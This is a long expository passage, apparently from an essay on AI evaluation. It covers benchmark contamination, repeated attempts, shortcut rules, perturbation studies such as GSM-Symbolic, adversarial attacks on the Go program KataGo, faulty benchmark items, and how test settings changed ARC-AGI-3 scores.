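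According to the paper's text, contaminated items also had lower discrimination, but its pooled figures are slightly higher for them, at 1.324 compared with 1.273. Lower difficulty is not clear evidence of memorisation either. In eight of the 12 benchmarks, models did slightly worse on the items flagged as being online. They did better on the flagged items in MMLU and in ARC, a set of school science questions, and most of the flagged items came from these two benchmarks. Those items may have been easier to begin with, if teachers and students share easier questions more often. Removing the flagged items left the ranking of the ten models unchanged.

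Wrong answer keys provide a more specific clue to memorisation. If a key marks a false answer as correct, a competent test-taker should usually fail the item, while one that memorised the key will pass it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* applied this idea to reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers during training. One reward model agreed with probable errors in the keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on the test items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark's preferences, and the answers alone can't show which.

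If a model has seen an item before, its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text) may contain a trace of it. Braun trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use these activations to separate test items from comparable unseen items. The probe has to separate the two sets better than their wording alone would allow, since otherwise it may only be detecting a difference in style.

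The procedure found no contamination in any model, even versions that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items, so a negative result doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated. One result looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 when Braun allowed for uncertainty in a correction the procedure makes. The procedure also requires access to the model's internals and a well-matched set of unseen items, which most benchmarks don't have.

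### Guesses and repeated attempts

Chance produces more passes when a model gets several attempts. If it solves an item with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. On a question with four options, pure guessing gives a 25% chance of this with one attempt, 44% with two and 94% with ten. Repeated attempts also help a model that has a small real chance of success. If that chance is 5% per attempt, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success.

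Scoring different items by different rules can create Guttman errors. Suppose a model passes an easy item 90% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. With one attempt at each, it fails the easy item and passes the hard one with probability 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. If the hard item instead gets 50 attempts and counts as passed if any attempt succeeds, this probability rises to 9.2%. The model is the same in both cases, so an evaluator should check how many attempts were allowed on each item before interpreting a mixed result.

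The usefulness of a best-of-many pass depends on whether someone can recognise the right answer. A programmer with reliable tests can run 50 attempts and keep one that works, but a patient who receives 50 different diagnoses can't check which one is right. Claim 1 is true in both cases if "ability" means getting the item right at least once, but the patient needs a model that is usually right.

Some guesses are better than chance because the options contain clues to the answer. Balepur and colleagues showed three models only the options, and the models' majority vote was correct on 49% of items. But the models could sometimes infer the question from the options, which takes relevant knowledge. Counting only the items where the models had not inferred the question reduced the share to 12%. A correct answer without the question is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than it first appears.

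### Right answers from unintended rules

A shortcut can also be a rule that works on the test but isn't the one its designers intended. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for such rules by asking models to state them. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside" and "above". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

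OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles in its best setting, compared with 73% for people. The people saw pictures, while o3 received the grids as text, with a number for each colour. Beger and colleagues then read the rules that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 gave with their answers, and judged whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some other way, or didn't fit them.

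In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by colour number and take the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but the numbers are arbitrary labels, so renumbering the colours could change the answer. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the objects by size and colour number and removed the first two. This also fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

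The models' rules captured the intended ideas considerably less often than people's did, so an evaluator who looked only at o3's score would overestimate its grasp of those ideas. o3 can still find a rule that fits the examples, and that may be all a user needs. Whether the pass supports claim 1 depends on which of these abilities the evaluator means.

Beger and colleagues found that the grid a model produced followed from the rule it stated in over 90% of the cases they examined. The stated rules are therefore useful evidence about how the models solved the puzzles, though a model could still reach an answer in one way and describe a different rule that leads to it.

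Sometimes the shortcut is that the question contains the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check of the original SWE-bench, which found that in about a third of successful fixes, the bug's description or comments already contained the solution. A model that copies that solution shows that it can read and apply a suggestion, but not that it can find the fix on its own.

### Whether tests for people work for models

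Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a general argument against inferring understanding from success on human tests. It has five steps:

1. Understanding a concept means being able to tell which examples fit it. An interpretation is a function f that gives each example a 1 if it fits and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, f*, is correct.
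2. Nobody can check every example, so a test uses a small set, S.
3. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku.
4. Test writers can therefore choose S so that each of these human misunderstandings leads to at least one wrong answer. A person who gets everything in S right must have the correct interpretation, f*. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set a "keystone".
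5. A model may have a misunderstanding that no person has, and may get everything in S right despite it.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that tests designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. It calls passing these tests without understanding the concepts "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages in the story about Potemkin.

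The five steps support the slightly weaker conclusion that a test designed for people might not work for models. Only experiments can show whether it does. The test works for models as long as S catches every misunderstanding they have, whether or not people share it. This would be guaranteed if models misunderstood exactly as people do, but it can also be true otherwise. For example, a model could misunderstand haiku in a way that no person does and still fail the test.

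Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. They treated a correct definition as the key sign that a model understood a concept. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but after a correct definition they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one.

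The model also had to classify examples by whether they fitted the concept. The reported failure rate for this task is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means chance performance. For yes-or-no questions, that is an error rate of about 27.5%.

These rates are good evidence that a correct definition from one of these models is a poor guide to whether it can use the concept. They are weaker evidence that the models have misunderstandings that people lack. A student can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and be unable to find one in a game, so a correct definition may not guarantee understanding even in people. Giving people the same tasks would show how often they define a concept correctly but fail to use it. Definitions are also common in reference works, so a model may have memorised them, and its correct answers would then be an ordinary case of contamination.

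A model can also fail to use a concept for reasons other than misunderstanding it. In one example, GPT-4o explained an alternating rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme as required, and then correctly judged that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues see incoherence in such cases. Another evaluator could say that the model knew the scheme but failed to carry it out, which would be a reason to reject claim 3 instead of claim 1.

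The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may be out of date. Even if the argument is right, a high score still predicts success on similar questions. A model that gets 95% on one random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another. But it is doubtful whether the score also predicts success at other uses of the same concepts.

### New proofs

Memory can't explain how OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026, because there was no earlier proof to copy. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a plausible but faulty argument would have failed. The proof would count even if it took an unexpected route, because any valid proof of the right statement settles the conjecture.

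The models probably drew on published techniques, as mathematicians do. Using known techniques to prove something new is part of the ability in question, so this doesn't weaken the case for claim 1. However, a single proof doesn't show how often the system succeeds. If a company tries 1,000 open problems and announces the ten it solves, the system's success rate is only 1%, even though all ten proofs are genuine.

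Suppose such a model then gets a simple multiplication wrong. The evaluator can't explain the contrast by saying that the proof was memorised or lucky. Either the proof didn't require the ability to multiply those numbers, which means giving up claim 2, or the model has that ability and something interfered with it, which means giving up claim 3.

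## Robustness: whether success survives small changes

If Model B passed item 5 from memory or by a shortcut, a small change to the item may make the model fail. Robustness is the degree to which a test-taker's success survives such changes. Researchers measure it by giving a model an original item and altered versions, then comparing the results.

The kind of change determines what a failure can show. Suppose the original problem is to find how many kiwis Oliver picks in total if he picks 44 on Friday and 58 on Saturday.

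| Kind of change | Example | Possible reasons for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, new form | "Oliver picks 58 kiwis on Saturday, after picking 44 on Friday" | The model relied on the wording, or it made a slip |
| Irrelevant material | "Five of the kiwis are smaller than average" | The model can't tell which facts matter, or it took the fact as a hint |
| Small edit that changes the logic | "He then eats five of them and counts the rest" | The model repeated a familiar solution, or the new item is harder |
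| Adversarial search | A program tries thousands of wordings until the model fails | The model has a weakness, which may be rare |

New names and numbers change the answer but not the method, so researchers usually treat them like a rewording.

Rewording a problem or editing its logic tests competence most directly, because it shows whether the model changes its answer when, and only when, it should. Adding irrelevant material tests competence only if picking out the relevant facts is part of the ability in question. Adversarial search mainly tests reliability, meaning how far a user can depend on the ability, because it looks for the worst case, however rare it is.

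Chance also causes some failures. If a model solves an item 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, two attempts at the same item will give one pass and one failure 18% of the time. An evaluator therefore has to repeat both the original item and the changed one to know how much of a difference comes from the change.

### New numbers in old problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known perturbation study, though it is now mostly of historical interest. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school mathematics questions from GSM8K into templates, filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 87% on the original questions to 79.1% on the new ones, and Phi-3.5-mini's fell from 88% to 82.1%, but GPT-4o's fell only from 95% to 94.9%. They suggested that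 models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

Critics replied that 100 original questions are too few to measure drops of this size. A score of 88 out of 100 has a 95% interval of about 80% to 93%, which includes Phi-3.5-mini's score on the new versions. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested each model separately and found that three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did better. Two of these four differences may come from a copying mistake, because the original paper lists the same score on the new versions for both variants of Gemma 7B, and again for both variants of Llama 3 8B. When the critics compared groups of models, they found weak evidence of a general decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but defend their own test,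 which treats the score on the 100 originals as exact.

The new questions also contained larger numbers. In one template, the original question involved 62 toys and the new versions involved between 100 and 500. ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in that template right 86.6% of the time with smaller numbers and 82.1% of the time with the larger ones. That 4.5-point gap is most of the model's overall drop, though it was estimated from a single template.

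Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that allows some templates to be harder than others. Eight showed a significant change, but only four still did once the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers. This weakens the case for a failure of reasoning, though losing significance doesn't prove that the effect is zero.

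The causes of the decline also seemed to differ between models. Phi-2's decline disappeared when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, and Gemma 2B's disappeared when it was prompted to list the quantities first. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent.

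The scores on the new versions also count against the simplest memory explanation, that GPT-4o had only memorised the answers to the 100 originals. If it had, changing the numbers should have brought its accuracy close to zero, but it still solved 94.9% of the new versions. It may have learned general patterns for solving such problems, but using a pattern that works for nearly any numbers is much of what people mean by being able to solve them.

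### Irrelevant clauses

Adding an irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. In one of Mirzadeh and colleagues' questions, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on questions with such a clause and 94.9% without it. The stronger o1-preview fell from 92.7% to 77.4%, and the small Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. An analysis in ICLR Blogposts found a significant drop for every model, so the statistical objections don't apply here.

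*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) examined whether the added clauses were really irrelevant. It repeated the test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the original questions, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. Across all 945 questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, the three models lost between zero and two percentage points, and none of the drops was significant.

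This is good evidence that current models can ignore a clause that clearly doesn't matter, but weaker evidence that the original drops came from ambiguity. GPT-5.5 may have rejected some clauses because they mislead models, even if most people would ignore them. In one rejected clause, the goods "were on sale for €12 each" last month, and many people would probably just use the current price. Asking people to answer the questions, or at least to judge the clauses, would be a better check.

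In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) compared the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B, which processes text through 80 successive layers, on related problems. They found four stages. The model had removed details such as names by layer 22, planned the operations by layer 36, filled in the numbers by layer 40, and computed the answer by layer 80.

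Qu and Gomes traced the failures on problems with irrelevant clauses to the planning stage. They identified a small set of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Some of these heads pushed the model towards the wrong plan, and others pushed against it. When they strengthened the opposing heads by a single fixed factor, the model solved about half of the problems it had failed. Such a simple change can't add the ability to plan a solution, so the model probably already had the ability to solve those problems, and the clause interfered with it. The remaining failures may have another cause.

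### Edits that make the item harder

Some edits look minor but add steps to the calculation. In one question from Mirzadeh and colleagues, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. An added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. A second added clause takes 25% off bills over $10, which reduces it further to $18.

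Adding one clause to each problem lowered the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's instruction-trained version from 79.1% to 68.1%, and adding a second lowered it to 41.8%. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 93.9% and then to 88.0%, while OpenAI's o1-preview did not decline. Some decline is normal even with a sound method, since someone who gets each step right 95% of the time solves 81% of four-step problems and 74% of six-step ones. Gemma's second drop was steeper than its first, which Mirzadeh and colleagues see as a sign of pattern matching. But they also note that an added clause doesn't always add exactly one step, so the second clause may have added more work than the first.

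In the RIDE project, Li and colleagues trained a model to rewrite competition problems and rewarded it when a rewrite was likely to be harder for models and still had a correct answer. They then tested 23 models on rewritten versions of 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 40 from the easier AMC. They reported an average performance drop of 21.73%.

That figure is relative to each model's original score, so weak models have a large influence on it. On the AIME problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from three correct answers to one, a drop of 67%. GPT-5 also lost two, going from 28 to 26, a drop of 7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost none. With only 30 problems, a loss of two could easily be due to chance.

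Many of the rewrites add steps or constraints, so a lower score may only show that the rewritten problems are harder. Li and colleagues therefore looked separately at rewrites that changed only the wording or numbers, or that added distracting information. Models went from right to wrong on these significantly more often than from wrong to right. This is better evidence of poor robustness, but it depends on the assumption that the changes would not affect people's performance, which the researchers did not test.

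### Scoring equivalent questions in pairs

An average score can hide a lack of robustness, because rewording the questions may make a model fail some it had passed and pass some it had failed. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) avoided this by scoring equivalent questions in pairs. Each question described a line of people in shuffled sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. The second version reversed some of the sentences, changing this one to "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffled them all again.

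Each pair has three possible results. If R is the share of pairs with both answers right, D the share with both wrong and U the share with exactly one right, then

R + D + U = 1 and average accuracy = R + U/2.

GPT-4.1's results on the shortest and longest lines were:

| People in the line | Average accuracy | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.3% | 97.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
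| 1,024 | 73.1% | 56.8% | 32.7% | 10.5% |

Guessing gives 50% on yes-or-no questions, so an accuracy of 73.1% is less impressive than it looks. A model that could solve 46% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would have the same accuracy and get both answers right in about 60% of pairs. GPT-4.1 got both right slightly less often.

Similar average scores can hide the effect of rewording a problem. Across all lengths, GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original wording and 72% on the other, a difference that was not significant. But in about a third of the pairs, it got one version right and the other wrong.

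Shuffling the sentences alone changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting them with "behind" lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. When the questions used "left" and "right" instead of "front" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, and it answered "yes" 78% of the time although only half the correct answers were "yes". Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, improved from 81.4% to 86.2% with the same change, so it went from scoring below GPT-4.1 to scoring above it.

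These failures are not evidence that GPT-4.1 can't carry out a thousand steps of reasoning. The person at the front of the line appears in only one sentence, which always puts them ahead of somebody, so a test-taker who notices this can answer by finding that sentence among the 1,023. A longer line gives the model more text to process but doesn't require it to make more inferences.

Letting a model reason before answering removed most of the failures. Across all lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting scored 99.9% on the original wording and 99.4% on the other wording. With 2,048 people, its scores fell to 94.0% and 65.0%, but Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented these questions, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

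They count a model as competent only if it answers every version correctly across the whole range of sizes. People might not meet this condition either, since few would read 1,023 shuffled sentences without a mistake unless they could take notes.

### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go largely by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games.

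The attacking program plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounding the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger and loses the whole group. Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer's help. A novice might struggle to carry it out, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that it is easy to teach novices to defend against it.

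Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

1. KataGo's developer had added hand-written ring positions to its training.
2. The researchers trained KataGo against an attacker, retrained the attacker, and repeated this for nine rounds.
3. They built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was the cause.

The first two defences worked well against attacks used in the program's training. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table shows the attackers' results when the defended program examined 65,536 positions before each move. That is far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level or, in the new program's case, at the level of top humans.

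| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Hand-written positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 42% |
| New type of network | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. However, most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring. The variations look much alike to people, but the programs had to learn each one separately. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally recapture in time.

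KataGo is still strong against ordinary opponents. Suppose a dangerous ring of stones appears in one ordinary game in 1,000, and KataGo always loses when it does. This lowers its win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, but an opponent who can create the ring every time wins every game. A system can therefore have high average skill and still do very badly in the worst case.

KataGo's losses also show that it cannot reliably judge whether a ring of stones is safe. A program can win nearly all ordinary games without this ability, so claim 2, that whoever can do the hard items can do the easy ones, is false here. Most people would have applied claim 2 and assumed that any superhuman player had the ability.

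### "It fails a trivial variant, so it never had the ability"

Critics of AI models often use perturbation results to reject claim 1, that success on the hard items shows the ability they require. Their argument has four steps:

1. The model solved the original item.
2. The variant requires no ability that the original doesn't.
3. The model failed the variant.
4. Therefore the model lacks the ability and solved the original in some other way.

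Small changes to a problem often make it harder. Larger numbers require more arithmetic, an extra price band requires another calculation, and an ambiguous clause requires a guess about what the questioner meant. A variant described as trivial may therefore not be as easy as the original, even for people.

Even if the first three steps are true, step 4 may not follow, because something may have interfered with the ability. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah. The critics' argument would imply that these people never knew the story. Llama's failures on problems with irrelevant clauses look similar, since a small internal adjustment corrected half of them.

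The argument is stronger when a model passes the original repeatedly and fails many variants that people find no harder, and stronger still if the wrong answers fit a specific alternative explanation. If Model B kept giving the old answer to item 5 after the numbers changed, memory would explain both its success and its failures, but memory would be a poor explanation if the model made a different arithmetic slip each time. Even a strong argument of this kind may only justify a narrower claim about the ability, such as that KataGo can play Go but can't be relied on to protect its rings of stones.

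Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the scores of a school student who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary so much when only the names change, but they didn't test students. A fair comparison would give people and models the same original problems and altered versions, with similar chances to take notes and check their work. It would include people who know the originals well, because familiarity makes an altered puzzle misleading. The evaluator would then compare how much each group's accuracy falls, because a person who starts at 70% and a model that starts at 95% can be equally robust.

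Comparing how well people and AI models withstand adversarial search requires people to face an equally determined attacker. The programs that beat the Go program KataGo trained on a huge number of games against a frozen copy of it, which could not learn from its losses. A human player would probably notice the attacker's trick after a few defeats, so anyone comparing the two has to specify whether the human may learn between games.

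## Easy failures that may not show a lack of ability

Model B's failures on the easy items may not support Claim 3, that it lacks the ability those items require. The answer key may have been wrong, B may have slipped, the test conditions may have interfered, or B may not have done its best. The evaluator needs to know which of these happened, because a second attempt can expose a slip but not a wrong key, and better tools won't help a model that refuses to answer.

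### Faulty items

One problem in SVAMP, a collection of elementary word problems, describes 14 bags with 28 cookies between them, and the question is how many bags there are. The correct answer is 14, but the answer key lists 2, which is 28 divided by 14. A model that understands the question is therefore marked wrong, and a model can get credit by dividing the two numbers without reading to the end.

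Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for such faults in samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete questions. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a fully reliable model should score 100%.

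They then compared how many errors models made, on average, before and after the cleaning:

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Average errors before and after | Share of errors due to faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (elementary word problems) | 300, 273 | 18.8, 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300, 274 | 10.1, 5.2 | 48% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 250, 164 | 56.2, 9.9 | 82% |
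| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200, 195 | 16.6, 15.0 | 10% |

Faulty items caused more than half of the errors on eight of the 14 benchmarks where this comparison was possible. They caused no errors on two sets of computer-generated logic puzzles.

These shares are approximate. Vendrow and colleagues attribute every error on a removed question to the question itself, but a model can fail an ambiguous question because it lacks the ability being tested. They also checked only the questions that at least one model failed, so they could have missed wrong answer keys that every model agreed with.

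Real failures remained after the cleaning. In one Winograd item, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. In another problem, a school has 67 classrooms of 66 students and buses with six seats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by six to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738, explaining that a fraction of a bus is impossible. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

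The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and the best of them, OpenAI's o1 at its high reasoning setting, already made no errors on ten of the fifteen benchmarks. Newer evidence of real failures comes from picture questions that Zhang and colleagues gave six models in 2026. GPT-5.5 had the highest score but got every question wrong on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. Faulty questions can't explain this, because each of the three people who took the test agreed with the answer key on at least 94% of the questions.

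### Finding faulty items from response data

Checking thousands of items by hand is expensive, so researchers use patterns in models' answers to decide which to check first. Truong and colleagues look for items that stronger models fail more often than weaker ones. Their reasoning starts from the Rasch model, in which a single ability explains the results:

1. Among models of equal ability, passing item j doesn't make passing item k any more or less likely.
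2. Any association between the two items across all models must therefore come from differences in ability.
3. The chances of passing j and k, written pⱼ and pₖ, both rise with ability, so they tend to be high for the same models and low for the same models.

In symbols, where X is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure,

Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) = Cov(pⱼ, pₖ) ≥ 0.

A benchmark item may be faulty if models that do better on the other items do clearly worse on it. The cookie problem would show this pattern if weak models divided 28 by 14 and got the answer key's 2, while strong models answered 14. Experts who inspected items flagged this way in nine benchmarks found faults in up to 84% of them.

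Faulty items can greatly change rankings when the models' scores are close. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before the corrections and the second-highest afterwards.

A sound test item can also be negatively associated with the other items if the test measures more than one ability. For example, an item that gives credit for answering a harmless request could look faulty among items that give credit for refusing harmful ones, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

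*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses the ceiling of the four-parameter model, which is the chance that an extremely able AI model gives the answer in the key. It fits each item with the ceiling fixed at 1 and again with it fixed at 0, then flags the item if 0 fits better. In one flagged item, an AI model had to choose the better of two solutions to a geometry problem. Both solutions gave the correct angle, 37°, but the key accepted only the shorter one.

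Of the 200 items that this method ranked as most suspicious, 95% had wrong answer keys according to a separate check. GPT-5.4 made that check by combining the judgements of several strong models, so if those models share a misconception, the check could mark a correct key as wrong.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, collected 20 answers from each model to each item, so that a single slip would not make a sound item look faulty. They flagged items on which success fell from weaker to stronger models by more than chance would explain. They flagged 3.8% of GSM8K items using models from the Qwen2.5 family and 28.1% using a mixture of families. The items were the same, so most of the extra flags probably reflect differences between the models. On GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, they flagged about half the items with every group of models. It is unlikely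 that half of these questions are faulty, and Hu and colleagues treat a flag only as a reason for review.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) lists four faults that can produce a suspicious pattern: a wrong answer key, faulty marking, ambiguity, and reliance on a skill the test isn't meant to measure. The paper's method ranks items for review but doesn't identify which fault is present.

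Deleting items only because strong models fail them would be a mistake. Suppose three items in a test of 100 have wrong answer keys and another five require something that no current model can do. A strong model that passes everything else scores 92%. If the evaluator corrects the three keys, the model's score rises to 95%. If the evaluator deletes all eight items, the model scores 100%, and the test no longer contains any evidence of the weakness.

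None of the six models got any of Zhang and colleagues' five questions about tangled loops right, but all three people got all five. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* treats unanimous disagreement with the key as a sign that the key is wrong, which would be misleading here. Even agreement on one alternative answer doesn't prove the key wrong. In the medical genetics test, several models wrongly named chromosome 22 as the smallest human chromosome. A reviewer should therefore judge the item by its content, preferably without knowing which models failed it.

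### Slips and stable failures

If the item is sound, the evaluator can give it to the model several more times. The first failure was probably a slip if the model usually passes, whereas a model that fails every time has a more stable problem.

In METR's data on software tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts they examined were all passes or all failures. If results depended only on how long a task takes humans, the model's general ability and chance, the expected share would be about 60%.

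The 83% includes sets in which the model passed every time, so it isn't the share of failures that recur. Part of the difference may also come from tasks that are harder or easier for every model than their length suggests. Either way, a failed attempt is a reason to think the model is less likely to pass that task on the next attempt.

Nguyen and Fithian represent this with a correlation, ρ, between attempts at the same task. It is 0 if attempts are independent and 1 if every attempt at a task has the same result. If the model's average success rate on such tasks is p, their formula implies that after n failures in a row, the chance of success on the next attempt is

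p(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + nρ).

For a model that passes half of such tasks on its first attempt, the chance of success on the next attempt is:

| Failures so far | Independent attempts (ρ = 0) | Correlated attempts (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% |
| 5 | 50% | 8% |

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but it would make the model fail five times in a row on 25% of tasks, compared with 3% if its attempts were independent. A user whose model has failed twice may therefore do better by changing the prompt or the tools than by retrying.

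An evaluator learns less about an ability from repeating one item than from using several items that need the ability. Twenty failures on one item would show convincingly that the model fails that item, but all 20 might come from one confusing phrase in the question.

*Blind Spots* (2026), a study of small models on programming and computing tasks, uses repeated attempts to divide a model's failures into two groups. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks on an average single attempt and 80% at least once in ten attempts. Of the 40 percentage points it loses on single attempts, 20 come from tasks it can solve, but not reliably. The other 20 come from tasks it never solved in ten attempts. It may still be able to solve some of those, because a model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt fails ten times in a row about 60% of the time.

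Wrong answers can also help explain why a model failed. Hu and colleagues measure how much a model's answers to an item vary, from 0, when it always gives the same answer, to 1, when it gives every answer that any model gave, each equally often. If B gave a different wrong answer to item 1 each time, it was probably guessing or making different slips. If it always gave the same one, it may have a consistent misunderstanding, or the answer key may be wrong.

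### Format, memory and tools

A stable failure can come from the test conditions. Sato told GPT-5.2 to reply to 127 × 82 with only the number, and it answered incorrectly. Many people who can multiply on paper would also get this wrong without writing anything down. The wrong answer is therefore weaker evidence about how well GPT-5.2 multiplies when it can write out the steps than about how well it multiplies when it can't.

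The way a model receives text can also cause failures. Models process text as tokens, which often contain several letters, so the input usually doesn't separate a word's letters. This is a common explanation for why models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry", a well-known failure that Vendrow and colleagues mention. An evaluator can test this explanation by putting spaces between the letters. If the model then counts correctly, it can count but had trouble separating the letters. Someone who needs to count letters in ordinary text still has to add the spaces or use another tool.

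The effect of test conditions was especially large on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the official test. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also removed the oldest moves when the record of moves became too long.

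OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning between moves and the software summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. The score measures how efficiently a player solves the games, so even people who solve them can score well below 100%.

OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, later found a similar effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, which ARC Prize adapts to each company's models, GPT-6 Astra also kept its private reasoning and a summary of earlier material. At the highest reasoning setting, the second setup raised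 its score from 63% to 99%.

A higher reasoning setting also helped much less when the model could keep its reasoning. The standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across settings, while the adapted score was always at least 96.7%. The later GPT-6.2 Astra showed a similar gap, scoring 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz.

These results make it hard to argue that GPT-6 Astra lacked the ability to work out the games. The adapted setup let the model use reasoning it had already produced, but didn't tell it the rules or suggest any moves. The higher score therefore mostly reflects an ability the model already had.

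The standard score still partly measures how well a model decides what to write down when it can keep only written notes. Astra was less successful under that restriction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defended its standard setup as a way to compare different companies' models fairly. ARC Prize now reports both scores. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under the same restriction, and the adapted score is more useful for predicting how a model will perform in a product that preserves its reasoning.

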